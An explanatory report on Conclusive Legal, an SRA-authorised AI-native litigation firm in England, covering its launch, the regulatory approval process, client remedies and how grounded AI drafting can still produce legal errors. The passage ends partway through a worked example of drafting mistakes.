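# Conclusive Legal: an AI-native litigation firm approved by the Solicitors Regulation Authority

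## The launch of Conclusive Legal and the system it works in

Conclusive Legal is a law firm in England that handles civil and commercial disputes, in which one person or business sues another over, for example, an unpaid invoice or a broken contract. Jessica Fitzgerald, a solicitor, formally launched it on 24 November 2026. Private investors funded the firm, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which authorises and disciplines solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, approved it. Fitzgerald says AI produces the first drafts and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. Clients pay a fixed price for each stage of a claim.

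Legal Futures, a news site for the legal profession, gives the fullest account of the launch in *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). *Former Linklaters solicitor launches AI-assisted legal document review clinic* (Dino, 2026), which relays a report from the *Law Society Gazette*, the magazine of the solicitors' professional body, adds that the firm specialises in disputes worth up to £100,000 and is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized businesses. The headlines describe the firm as a litigation firm and a document review clinic, and both are right, because it runs claims as far as trial and also reviews single documents that clients bring to it. Neither article names the investors or gives the amount they invested or the date of the SRA's approval.

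Fitzgerald told Legal Futures that business owners drop valid claims because they think they cannot afford a solicitor and do not know what the bill will be. She also has in mind people who already use AI for their legal problems without the protection of regulation or a law firm's insurance. The firm supports the first point with government research, which Dino repeats, that businesses meet three legal issues a year on average and seek professional advice in only 25 percent of cases. That is a gap in advice, but the figure does not measure how many of the other cases were worth suing over, and a business may sensibly settle many of them itself.

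### The founder and her colleagues

Fitzgerald qualified as a chartered legal executive in 2021 and as a solicitor in 2022. Chartered legal executives are lawyers who qualify through their own professional body, usually while working in a law firm. She spent 19 months as a litigation case manager at Linklaters, one of the few large London firms known as the magic circle. She then joined CBG, a central London firm, as a consultant solicitor.

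The headline "Former Linklaters solicitor" is therefore imprecise. Dino opens with "a former Magic Circle solicitor" and gives the actual post only in the next paragraph. Legal Futures does not date the 19 months, so Fitzgerald may well have held a solicitor's qualification while she was there, but no one has reported that Linklaters employed her to advise clients as one of its solicitors. The same article credits her with "12 years of litigation experience". She first qualified as a lawyer in 2021, so more than half of those years must have come before then and were not spent as a solicitor. That earlier experience may still be useful, because claims of this size depend heavily on procedure, which people learn by doing it.

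The launch coverage mentions two colleagues: Imran Ahmad, an experienced solicitor who specialises in property disputes, and Gavin Renwick, a solicitor-advocate. England and Wales have two main kinds of lawyer. Solicitors deal with the client, write the letters and run the case, while barristers mostly argue cases in court and give specialist opinions, usually when instructed by a solicitor. A solicitor-advocate is a solicitor with the extra qualification to argue cases in the higher courts, so Renwick could take on some hearings for which the firm would otherwise have to hire a barrister. Dino reports that the firm will also use outside barristers, depending on the case.

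Both men are consultants. Fitzgerald told Legal Futures that she was looking for more consultants and eventually wanted to hire employees. If a solicitor must check every document, the firm can take on only as much work as its solicitors have time to check, and no one has reported how many hours the two consultants work for it.

### "AI-native" and "human first"

"AI-native" is a trade label with no legal definition. *The AI-native law firm* (Vajpei and Mishra, 2025) uses the term for firms that build their service around AI from the start, unlike older firms that add software to their existing way of working. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) instead uses it for firms where technology does the work that associates, the salaried lawyers below partner, do in a traditional firm.

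Fitzgerald's description meets both definitions. She compares the AI to a junior lawyer "doing the grunt work", and the firm is new, so it had no older practice to convert. The label would be false if solicitors wrote most of the drafts, from scratch or from their own templates, and used AI only to tidy them. One test is whether the firm could do the same work at the same price and speed without its AI. Fitzgerald says the technology cuts cost and time significantly, but she has not published the figures that would settle the question, such as the hours a solicitor spends on each document.

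Conclusive does not fit neatly into any of the four types of firm that Wooff describes. Its pricing resembles that of the "full AI law firm", in which a platform generates routine work, lawyers oversee it and clients pay per output. But Wooff's example of that type is Garfield, a debt-recovery firm whose customers need never speak to a lawyer, while Conclusive sells calls with a solicitor as part of its package. Its way of working is closer to the "senior-led fractional AI firm", in which a few experienced lawyers rely heavily on AI and handle strategy themselves, but Wooff's example of that type charges a monthly retainer. The "data-driven boutique" and the "AI-powered partnership" are less similar, since Wooff's examples of them serve investors and large commercial clients.

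"Human first" is less clear, because the AI drafts documents before a solicitor reviews them. In a statement that Dino quotes, Fitzgerald contrasted her firm with AI tools that "stop at the AI" and described a service that begins with a call to a qualified solicitor. She told Legal Futures that strategy was the biggest value solicitors still provide. Her remarks amount to a promise that a solicitor will speak to the client early, and another that a solicitor will read everything the AI writes and change it if necessary. A client can check whether the call took place and whether the caller was a solicitor, but would find it much harder to check the review. The firm would break the second promise if a solicitor left even one document unread or approved drafts too fast to have read them properly.

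Three days after Conclusive's launch, *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) described Kyra Law, which advises startups for fixed fees. Like Conclusive, Kyra is "AI-native", and its co-founder Joey Irwin also stressed that nothing leaves the firm except through a qualified solicitor. Kyra is not currently regulated, so a client cannot tell from either description whether a firm is regulated.

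### What only authorised people may do

Kyra can work that way because English law leaves most legal work open to anyone. Giving legal advice needs no authorisation, and nor does helping someone to resolve a dispute out of court. The exceptions are the six "reserved legal activities" in *Legal Services Act 2007, Section 12* (2007):

- the exercise of a right of audience, which means appearing before a court, addressing it and questioning witnesses
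- the conduct of litigation, which means issuing court proceedings, pursuing or defending them, and doing the tasks that go with them
- reserved instrument activities, which means preparing certain formal documents about property or court proceedings
- probate activities, which means preparing the papers needed to deal with a dead person's estate
- notarial activities, the traditional work of notaries
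- the administration of oaths

The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* notes that carrying on any of these without entitlement is a criminal offence. (The Board oversees the regulators of the legal professions, including the SRA.) An exemption allows people to sue or defend on their own behalf.

Only some steps in an ordinary money claim require authorisation. Anyone may write the letter before claim, the formal letter sent before suing. Issuing the claim at court on someone else's behalf is conduct of litigation, which only an authorised person, such as a solicitor with a practising certificate, may do. The particulars of claim, the document that sets out the claimant's case, appear to count as reserved instruments when someone else prepares them for the claimant. Speaking for the client at trial generally requires a right of audience. A business that wants to offer all of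 these steps, as Conclusive does, must therefore be regulated.

Many AI-based legal services are unregulated, and government praise for a service does not mean that a regulator has approved it. According to *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026), in late November 2026 the government named four companies that use AI to widen access to justice, three of which were unregulated. The three were the divorce service amicable, which is also setting up a regulated law firm; the employment law service Valla; and Contend, whose AI assistant explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents. The fourth, Law Fairy, works mainly on immigration and has SRA authorisation.

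### Why the approval stops at the border

The United Kingdom has three legal systems: one for England and Wales, one for Scotland and one for Northern Ireland. Each has its own courts and its own arrangements for regulating solicitors. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) approved Garfield in 2025, its announcement, *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, referred to legal services "in England and Wales". Writers on the subject are often less precise. Vajpei and Mishra, for instance, call the regulator the "UK Solicitors Regulation Authority".

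The civil court rules cover the same territory. They do not extend to Scotland, Northern Ireland, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man, according to Justclaim's *Small Claims Guide*. A company in Glasgow could hire Conclusive to sue a customer in an English county court if the claim belonged there, but the SRA's approval would not entitle the firm to bring a case for that company in a Scottish court.

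### The four tracks

Once a defendant files a defence, the court assigns the claim to one of four procedural tracks. The track determines how much procedure the case involves and much of its cost. Part 26 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which the Ministry of Justice publishes, sets out which track a claim normally goes on.

| Track | Normal value of claim | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims | Up to £10,000 | Lower limits for personal injury and for tenants' repair claims |
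| Fast | Over £10,000 and up to £25,000 | Trial of one day at most; oral evidence from no more than one expert per party in a field, and in no more than two fields |
| Intermediate | Over £25,000 and up to £100,000 | Trial of three days at most; oral evidence from no more than two experts per party; one claimant against one or two defendants, or two claimants against one |
| Multi-track | Over £100,000 | Also takes smaller claims that do not fit elsewhere, and some types of claim at any value |

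A claim's track depends first on its value, but other features can change it. A £20,000 claim that needs a two-day trial would normally move up to the intermediate track because the trial is too long for the fast track. A £60,000 claim against three defendants would normally go to the multi-track because it has too many parties for the intermediate track, though the court may keep it on the intermediate track if it thinks that just. Claims for something other than money, such as an order about a boundary, can go on the fast or intermediate track only if the court considers this to be in the interests of justice, which matters for a firm that takes property disputes.

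These conditions also explain an apparent mismatch in the launch coverage. Dino reports a £100,000 ceiling, which is the upper limit of the intermediate track, while Legal Futures reports that Conclusive quotes individually for multi-track claims. Both can be true, since a claim worth less than £100,000 may still be assigned to the multi-track. The firm may also treat the ceiling as a description of its usual work and quote for larger claims, but a client would have to ask.

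After the court receives the defence, a court officer provisionally chooses a track. The parties then answer a questionnaire about the case, and the court allocates the claim. A client who buys the early stages of a fast-track claim is therefore relying on a forecast of the court's decision. If the other side never files a defence, the court does not need to choose a track.

### Who pays at the end

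The general rule in Part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules is that the loser pays the winner's legal costs, though the court may decide otherwise, for example because of how a party behaved. These costs can include solicitors' and barristers' fees, court fees and experts' fees, but Witan Solicitors' guide *Costs Orders in Litigation* says winners rarely recover everything. On the small claims track, winners typically recover very little of their legal costs. On the fast and intermediate tracks, the loser normally pays set sums from a table towards the winner's legal costs, known as fixed recoverable costs.

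A fixed price caps what the client pays Conclusive for the covered work, but not what the client may owe the opponent after losing. Dino reports that Fitzgerald warns of costs orders against people who rely on AI-written documents containing legal errors or invented cases.

### How much anyone outside the firm can confirm

Less than a fortnight after the launch, the public record on Conclusive consisted of the firm's own website and a few reports in the trade press. The reports are not really independent of one another, since Legal Futures interviewed Fitzgerald and Dino relied on the *Gazette* and a statement from Fitzgerald. Neither report quotes a client, an opponent, a judge or an outside expert who has tried the system, and neither mentions a finished case. Kyra at least gave Rose a client count, a self-reported figure of more than 150 in roughly its first six months.

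The evidence for the firm's prices, SRA approval and lawyers' qualifications is better than the evidence for its claims about its AI. The prices are offered to the public, and a client can hold the firm to a quote. The approval and qualifications are on official record, so a false statement about them would be easy to expose. Fitzgerald is the only source for statements about how well the AI works, how much time it saves and how closely solicitors read its drafts, and she has an obvious interest in presenting these favourably.

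Anyone thinking of hiring the firm can check part of this for free. The SRA's online register lists regulated firms and the solicitors who work in them. Companies House, the UK's register of companies, lists a company's directors and, in most cases, anyone who controls more than a quarter of it, which might identify the larger investors. Information on whether the business is covering its costs will take longer to appear there, because a new private company normally has 21 months from its formation to file its first accounts.

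## Getting an AI-based law firm approved, and what approval protects

The SRA has no separate licence for AI-based law firms. Their founders make the same application as anyone else who opens a law firm, and the SRA investigates further if it thinks the business model carries a particular risk.

### Choosing the type of firm

An applicant first has to work out which of three types of firm it is setting up, which depends on who will own and run the business. The type affects the fees listed in the SRA's *Apply for authorisation of a new firm* (2026).

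| Type | Who owns and runs it | Application fee |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised sole practice | One solicitor practising alone, not through a company | £200 |
| Recognised body | Lawyers only, in a partnership or company | £200 |
| Licensed body | Lawyers together with people who are not lawyers | £2,000, plus £150 for each person the SRA must approve |

New firms also pay a regulatory fee. A recognised body or sole practice authorised in November or December 2026 pays £800, while a licensed body pays an amount based on its estimated turnover. A firm that will hold clients' money must also contribute to the SRA's Compensation Fund, and the contribution is £2,170 for firms authorised in those two months.

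"Licensed body" is the legal name for an alternative business structure (ABS). Under Part 5 of the *Legal Services Act 2007*, a firm needs an ABS licence if someone who is not an authorised person manages it or has an interest in it, for example by holding shares or controlling votes. A firm therefore enters the ABS regime when an outside investor buys shares in it, but not when someone only lends it money and takes no shares or votes.

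Legal Clarity, a Birmingham company that drafts legal documents for businesses, could operate without regulation because it did no reserved work. It eventually became an ABS. Its head of legal practice said it had not sought regulation earlier because it had a non-lawyer investor, according to Legal Futures' *The commercial law firm that came in from the cold*. *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that a European firm whose AI agents do most of the preparation for its legal work plans to apply for ABS status in 2027.

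Conclusive Legal has private investors, so it may well be an ABS, but neither Legal Futures nor Dino says which type of firm it is. If any investor is not a lawyer and holds shares, the firm needs an ABS licence. If the investors only lent money, or are all solicitors, it could be a recognised body. Its entry on the SRA's register would show which it is. The type matters more to someone copying the model than to a client, because the rules on insurance and complaints cover all three types.

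### The people the SRA has to accept

The SRA's *How we make our decision to authorise a firm* says the regulator must be satisfied about the owners and managers, the firm's ability to follow the rules, and the public interest. It assesses the managers as a group, so two people who are acceptable separately may be unsuitable together. It also looks at anyone who could influence them, which could include an investor.

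If none of the managers has run a firm before, the SRA may ask for documents such as the complaints procedure and the letters explaining the service to clients. The launch coverage mentions no earlier management post for Fitzgerald, so she may have had to supply some of these.

The firm also needs a lawyer with at least three years in practice to supervise its work. This person can be a manager, an employee or an outside consultant. Fitzgerald qualified as a solicitor in 2022, so she could probably fill the role.

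Every firm must have a compliance officer for legal practice (COLP), who takes reasonable steps to make sure the firm follows the SRA's rules, and a compliance officer for finance and administration (COFA), who does the same for its handling of money. One person can currently hold both posts. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, holds both, according to the firm's entry in the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, which uses the older titles "head of legal practice" and "head of finance and administration".

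### Insurance and evidence

An applicant must send the SRA an insurance certificate or an unexpired quote from an insurer in the SRA's scheme. The minimum cover is £2 million or £3 million, depending on the type of organisation. A firm that none of these insurers will cover therefore cannot open. An insurer could lose money if the AI makes expensive mistakes, but a quote does not prove that the insurer examined the software.

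When the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield, it said it had sought reassurance about the firm's processes for checking the quality of work, keeping client information confidential and avoiding conflicts of interest. A firm has a conflict if, for example, it acts for both sides of a dispute, so a firm that takes on clients through a website needs to check each new client and opponent against its existing clients before it starts work.

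The SRA has since set out its expectations on confidentiality in more detail. In *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice issued in August, it told firms to enter client information into AI systems only with suitable contractual, technical and organisational safeguards. Firms should satisfy themselves that the data stays in a secure environment, that unauthorised outsiders cannot see it, that no one trains a model on it without explicit authorisation, and that no one keeps it longer than necessary. Fitzgerald says Conclusive's system is built on a frontier model. If another company runs that model, much of this protection depends on its contract with Conclusive, which a client could ask about.

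The SRA aims to decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application, but may take up to 180. It can approve the firm, approve it with extra conditions, or refuse, which it says is rare. In one of its examples of refusal, a solicitor had apparently been offering reserved services through an unauthorised company and would not accept that anything was wrong. Founders who start with an unregulated AI product and apply later may reveal an offence in their application if their company has already been issuing claims for customers.

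### How Garfield got through

Garfield, which handles debts of up to £10,000, has the fullest public record of approval of any AI-based firm. Its licence took effect on 14 March 2025. In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Young describes a "very exhaustive" process that lasted eight months and covered the product, the people and the risks.

Eight months is a long time even for an ABS. According to an adviser's undated article on a Law Society website, recent approvals took about three to four months for an ABS and as little as six weeks for a recognised body. Garfield was the first firm of its kind, which probably explains much of the difference, and Young may have counted discussions from before the application was complete. No one has reported how long Conclusive waited.

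According to the SRA's announcement, Garfield's system cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases, and it takes a step only when the client has approved it. The firm would monitor claims more closely during the launch phase, and named solicitors would answer for everything the system produced and for anything that went wrong. Young told the *Law Society Gazette* that he was checking every output himself at first, but accepted that he could not keep doing this if the business grew quickly.

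It is less clear whether these limits are legally part of the licence. The *Gazette* reports that the SRA made the ban on case law and the need for client approval conditions of the firm's approval. But Garfield's register entry contains only general conditions. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* uses the same wording for Pure Business Law, an ABS with no reported connection to AI. The SRA says it publishes any conditions it imposes on a firm's authorisation. Most likely, Garfield designed its system with these limits, or agreed to do so, and the SRA relied on that when it approved the firm. If Garfield later let its system cite cases, the SRA might have no specific licence condition to enforce, though it could still use its general rules or add a condition.

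The SRA described its February 2026 authorisation of LawFairy, an immigration firm, in plainer terms. A spokesperson told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that the SRA had authorised it in the same way as any other law firm. Thomas describes LawFairy as delivering its services entirely through AI, but the firm says its software applies fixed legal rules and does not generate likely answers, which is closer to the headline of Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*. Such a system has much less scope to invent a case, so the SRA could have applied the same tests to both firms and still had more questions for Garfield.

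Neither report of Conclusive's launch mentions special conditions. That is weak evidence that there are none, since a short news story could easily omit them, and the register is the place to check. The SRA might not have wanted to impose Garfield's limits on Conclusive, because the firm says a solicitor checks every document, and because a ban on citing case law would be a serious handicap in larger claims, which are more likely to depend on it.

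### What approval does and does not show

An approved firm has satisfied the SRA that its managers are suitable, that it has the required officers and insurance, and that it can follow the rules. The SRA bases much of this judgement on documents and answers from the applicant.

Approval does not show that the AI is accurate. Even with Garfield, where the SRA looked at the product and the risk of hallucinations, it published no test results, error rate or pass mark. The SRA may have seen the system work, but outsiders cannot tell how well it performed or what standard it had to meet. There is also no sign that the SRA has verified Fitzgerald's claims about her own system's accuracy. A firm can fairly advertise that the SRA regulates it, but describing its AI as "SRA-approved" would be misleading.

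Daniel Lundqvist, an officer of the International Bar Association's technology law committee, told Thomas that the SRA allows AI-led services only in "narrow, standardised areas of law". Conclusive offers a much broader service, up to individually priced multi-track claims. I suspect the SRA regards Conclusive as a firm of solicitors who use AI, though it may have become more permissive since Lundqvist spoke.

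### If the work is wrong

Approval is more useful to a client after something has gone wrong. The client can then complain to the firm, go to the Legal Ombudsman, sue for negligence or report the firm to the SRA, and may need more than one of these.

A client complains to the firm first. Firms have eight weeks to respond, according to the complaints page of the law firm Moriarty Law. This is the quickest way to get a document corrected or a fee refunded, but the firm is judging its own work, and court deadlines still apply while the client waits. A client with a hearing next week should get the mistake fixed before disputing the bill.

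A client who is still unhappy, or has heard nothing after eight weeks, may be able to go to the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about poor service by lawyers for free. The complaint must reach the Ombudsman within 12 months of the client discovering the problem and within six months of the firm's final response, according to the legal notices of the law firm MinterEllison. The service is open to individuals and very small businesses, broadly those with fewer than ten staff, so many of the small and medium-sized companies that Conclusive wants as clients are too big to use it.

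The Legal Ombudsman can look at complaints about wrong advice, as well as delays and unexpected bills. According to its guidance, it considers whether the lawyer's view was reasonable at the time. It finds a failing if the advice looks obviously wrong. According to OmbudSRA, a business that sells help with complaints, the Ombudsman can award at most £50,000 in compensation. A client who lost a £90,000 claim because of a missed deadline could not recover the whole loss this way, and the Ombudsman cannot reopen the court case.

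Complaints may soon cost firms more. Santosh Pandey, a solicitor seeking approval for a new practice, sets out the Ombudsman's proposed case fees in Legal Futures' *Regulate sole practices on evidence, not turnover* (2026). A firm would pay £200 if the complaint ended early, £750 after an investigation and £1,500 if an ombudsman decided it. Conclusive's cheapest document review costs £295, so refunding the client would often cost less than defending the work, even if the work was good.

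For a large loss, the client may have to sue the firm for negligence. The firm's insurance should cover a successful claim, but the client must show that the work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent solicitor and caused a loss. A client whose original claim was hopeless may have lost nothing, however bad the drafting. The client will probably need another law firm and could have to pay costs if the negligence claim fails. Blaming the software would not help Conclusive, because the SRA's warning notice makes solicitors accountable for their work however they prepared it.

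The SRA deals with misconduct. *Complaints handling procedure*, a client guide from another law firm, Dawson Cornwell, lists dishonesty, lost money and unfair treatment as examples of what to report to the SRA. The SRA can discipline a solicitor or restrict a firm, but it does not compensate clients for poor work. Its Compensation Fund may replace money that a solicitor stole or failed to account for.

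Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, doubts whether complaints systems are ready for services in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. That should be less of a problem at Conclusive, provided it records which solicitor approved each document.

### If the firm closes mid-case

A small firm can close because it runs out of money or loses a key person, but its clients' cases continue. A client would need to find another solicitor or continue as a litigant in person, and would have to meet the court's deadlines either way.

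If a firm closes without arranging for anyone to take over, the SRA can intervene by taking control of the firm's files and client money. According to the SRA's *News archive*, the regulator learned on 2 February 2026 that PM Law, a group based in Sheffield, had closed unexpectedly, and announced its intervention two days later. An intervention helps clients recover their papers and money, but the SRA does not take over their cases.

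The compulsory insurance includes six years of cover after a firm closes, so a client can still claim for earlier negligence. It does not pay for a new solicitor to do work that the old firm never started. A client who pays for one stage at a time has less to lose than one who pays for several in advance. A client may also want to ask whether the firm keeps advance payments in a client account, separate from its own money.

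If a sole practitioner dies or becomes incapacitated, the SRA's emergency arrangements allow a colleague or representative who is also a solicitor to apply to run the practice for up to 12 months. These arrangements cover only recognised sole practices, so they would not help if Conclusive operates through a company. Its clients would then depend on whatever cover Fitzgerald has arranged with the other solicitors.

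### How closely the SRA watches approved firms

The collapse of PM Law also exposed weaknesses in how the SRA monitors firms. *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law* (Rose, 2026) reports that an independent review found the SRA had chances to act long before the firm collapsed. Different parts of the SRA held relevant information, but no one combined it to see how serious the problem was. Clients of PM Law and Axiom Ince, which had failed earlier, lost about £100 million in total.

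The Legal Services Board had already ordered the SRA to make improvements after Axiom Ince. A separate review by the Berkeley Partnership, a consultancy, found that the SRA had fully completed 48 of the 60 steps in its action plan. But the consultants had not yet seen enough evidence that the changes worked in practice, and the Board decided to take further enforcement action.

These failures involved client money, which is a different danger from bad AI drafting. A litigation firm may also hold much less client money than a firm that handles house purchases. The failures still matter to Conclusive's clients because they show that a firm can stay authorised for a long time while serious problems build up.

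On 30 November 2026, six days after Conclusive launched, the SRA was consulting on its draft strategy for 2027 to 2030. Rose (2026) reports in *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"* that the SRA called its traditional approach "too reactive and narrow". Under the plan, most firms would mainly supply routine data. Firms with higher or growing risks could expect further information requests, targeted reviews or a period of closer supervision, which would ease as the risks fell.

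Using AI could well bring a firm closer attention from the SRA. The regulator received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal. It also promised to monitor Garfield closely. In Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), the law graduate Eleonora Dimitrova predicts that supervisors will ask why a firm chose its system, what risks it identified beforehand and how it understood the flow of data. Dimitrova also argues that checking the output, Conclusive's main safeguard, is not a "primary control". I think this goes too far, because the SRA puts heavy weight on verifying what goes to court in its warning notice. But a firm that could show only that a solicitor had read each draft would struggle to answer the questions Dimitrova predicts.

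### The paused £600,000 limit

The SRA also wants to stop one person from both running a firm and overseeing its compliance once the firm reaches a certain size. The Legal Services Board approved new rules on 31 July 2026. As Pandey describes them, a sole owner-manager could not be the COLP or COFA of a firm with a turnover above £600,000. If the turnover was below that but the firm held more than £2 million of client money, the owner-manager could still be the COLP but not the COFA.

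The rules were due to start taking effect in January 2027, but the SRA paused them under pressure from the profession, according to *SRA announces "pause" to compliance officer rule changes* (Rose, 2026), published on 30 September. The limit therefore does not currently apply to anyone. *SRA pushes "proactive supervision" as it mulls compliance role reform* (Rose, 2026) reported that the SRA was still considering changes in October.

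Pandey calls the £600,000 figure "a ceiling on growth", because a successful sole practitioner would have to pay someone else to do the compliance work, and that person would probably know less about the firm's finances. Pandey has a personal stake in the argument, but also passes on a good question from a group of conveyancers, who asked whether the problems in the firms that collapsed were found by compliance officers or by accountants, banks, whistleblowers and clients. If compliance officers rarely find such problems, appointing different ones may not help much. According to the *Law Society Gazette*, the SRA's reasoning is that breaches are more likely to go undetected or unreported when the person in charge also does the checking.

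The limit could affect Conclusive if the SRA revives it in a similar form. The firm lists a price of £12,265, before disbursements, for a typical intermediate-track case that goes to trial, so about 49 such cases in a year would take it past £600,000. That is a lot for a founder and two consultants, but not for the larger firm Fitzgerald hopes to build. No one has reported who holds Conclusive's compliance roles or whether Fitzgerald is its only owner. Having investors as co-owners would not necessarily exempt the firm, because the SRA's draft also used the £600,000 figure to restrict who could hold the roles in firms with several owners or managers. If Fitzgerald does hold both roles, she might have to give them up as the firm grew and pay for a replacement out of its fixed prices.

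## Producing the first draft with AI

Conclusive has published little about how its AI writes a draft. Fitzgerald told Legal Futures that the AI can use only a "proprietary document engine", a constantly updated collection of trusted sources and authorities. The engine is built on top of a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available. The collection presumably includes case law, since lawyers use "authorities" to mean legislation and decided cases. Dino describes technology that checks documents against court rules and looks for errors that litigators often see.

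Legal Futures describes writing a first draft, while Dino describes checking an existing document, perhaps one the client wrote. Conclusive sells both services and may use the same software for both, but a system that is good at one can be poor at the other. Checking can be done by working through a list of common problems, whereas drafting requires deciding what the document should say, which includes noticing what the client has not mentioned.

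### What the firm has not disclosed

Neither article names the frontier model or the company that runs it, or lists the sources in the engine. Those sources could be a full database of legislation and judgments, a few hundred documents that Fitzgerald chose, or mainly the firm's own templates. The relevant case may be missing from a small library and is harder to find in a large one.

"Constantly updated" is also vague. It could mean an automatic feed of new legislation and judgments, or a solicitor adding documents after noticing a change in the law. The firm has not said who decides what goes in, how long that takes, or whether anyone removes material that is no longer correct.

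The most important unanswered question is how the firm enforces the word "only". It may simply instruct the model to rely on the engine, which the model can fail to do. Or it may run separate software that rejects any citation from outside the engine, which is much safer. The firm has good commercial reasons to keep its exact instructions to the model secret, but it could say which method it uses without helping its competitors.

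### How grounded drafting generally works

Fitzgerald's description fits a common technique called grounding, which means giving a model selected sources and requiring it to base its answer on them. Engineers call the usual version retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares RAG to letting the model work with an open book.

Models do badly at citing cases from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) asked 21 models to supply or complete citations of US cases without giving them any sources, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. On tasks of this kind, all but one gave a specific but wrong or barely relevant authority more than 94 percent of the time.

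A typical grounded system for drafting court documents works roughly as follows. Conclusive has not confirmed that its own system takes these steps.

1. The client answers questions and uploads papers such as the contract, invoices and emails. The software picks out names, dates and sums, and a good system asks about anything missing.
2. The software searches its library, which it has already split into short passages. A keyword search looks for the same words. A search by meaning converts each passage into a list of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers resemble those of the query. A second model may then put the results in a better order.
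3. The software combines the best passages with the client's facts and a set of instructions, and sends them all to the model. The model never sees the rest of the library.
4. The model writes the draft, applying the passages to the facts.
5. The software checks the citations. It can look up whether each case exists and compare quotations with the original, and it can ask a model whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. It may also consult a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated a case.

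Companies now sell tools for the last step. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes one that looks through drafts for invented citations, altered quotations and misdescribed cases.

The search in the second step can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested GPT-5 with two search methods on questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. With keyword search, 20 percent of its answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support, compared with 36 percent with search by meaning. But Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, found that keyword search of Canadian case law returned far fewer of the relevant cases than search by meaning. A firm therefore has to test its search on its own library and kind of work. A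 client can learn little about the quality of Conclusive's search from the fact that it uses a frontier model.

### Is there "no room" for hallucinations?

Fitzgerald told Legal Futures that confining the AI to the engine left "no room" for hallucinations, meaning invented or wrong content that a model presents as fact. That claim could be almost true of invented cases, if software rejects every citation it cannot match to the library. Such errors are also the easiest to find, because a cited rule "either exists or it doesn't", as the Law Gazette quotes a director of the document automation company Avvoka as saying.

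The claim is wrong for the rest of the document. Grounding gives the model sources without removing what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may follow its training instead of the supplied passages, for example when a special rule conflicts with a general one that was far more common in its training data. The model also has to apply the law to the client's facts. No judgment or textbook states that a particular café owes a particular joiner £18,400, so the model must write that itself and can get it wrong even with perfect sources. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) warns that grounded systems can produce text that looks well supported but contains inferences the sources do not justify.

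Bigger companies have made similar promises and dropped them. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) compares old and new versions of their websites. In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but later changed the wording to "trustworthy". Casetext said its CoCounsel tool did not make up facts because it answered only from known, reliable sources, an argument very close to Fitzgerald's. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext, now tells CoCounsel users to verify everything. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

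A law firm's internal AI system can fail too. *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) describes how AI gave a junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons false text for an insolvency rule. *Pinsents’ botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* (Law Society of Ireland) identifies the tool as the firm's internal system.

### Five errors in a claim for an unpaid invoice

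A simple invented claim shows what can still go wrong. A joinery company makes and fits two counters for a café, which is also a company, and the café does not pay. Correct particulars of claim might say:

1. The Claimant makes and fits shop furniture. The Defendant runs a café.
2. By a written contract dated 2 March 2026, the Claimant agreed to make and fit two counters for £18,400, payable within 30 days of completion.
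3. The Claimant completed the work on 28 April 2026.
4. The Defendant has paid nothing.
5. The Claimant claims £18,400, and interest at 11.75% a year under the Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act 1998.

First, the search for law on interest could retrieve the wrong source, such as section 69 of the County Courts Act 1984, a general power under which claimants commonly ask for 8 percent. The Late Payment Act, which covers debts between businesses, gives the joiner 8 percent on top of the Bank of England's base rate. The draft would therefore claim £1,472 a year instead of £2,162. A citation checker would pass the citation because the section is real and the draft describes it accurately.

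Searches make this kind of mistake because passages can share words or a subject without raising the same legal issue. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a user asked what to do about a former partner who kept entering their home. Two systems retrieved a case in which police had entered a murder suspect's home. Both situations involve entering a home without permission, but the police case doesn't help someone trying to keep out a former partner.

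A draft can also cite a real case for a rule the case does not support. In *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), a decorator furnished a flat and some of the work was defective. The Court of Appeal made the customer pay the price less the cost of fixing the defects. The model might cite the case as authority that a customer who keeps defective furniture must pay in full. A checker that confirms only that the case exists would approve the citation, even though the case supports a deduction for the café as well as payment to the joiner.

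Errors like this may be far more common than invented law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations from 15 general models. About 45 percent pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, while 1.6 percent pointed to one that did not exist. GPT-5.4 got 90 percent of its citations right, while the weakest model got 23 percent right. The mix may differ for English case law, but a firm checking only for invented citations would have missed most of the errors in this study.

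The third error is using outdated law. The correct interest rate depends on the base rate on 31 December 2025, which was 3.75 percent. If the library still holds a guide from early 2025, when the relevant base rate was 4.75 percent, the draft may claim interest at 12.75 percent and overstate it by £184 a year. Adding the new rate to the library does not solve this unless someone also removes or labels the old one.

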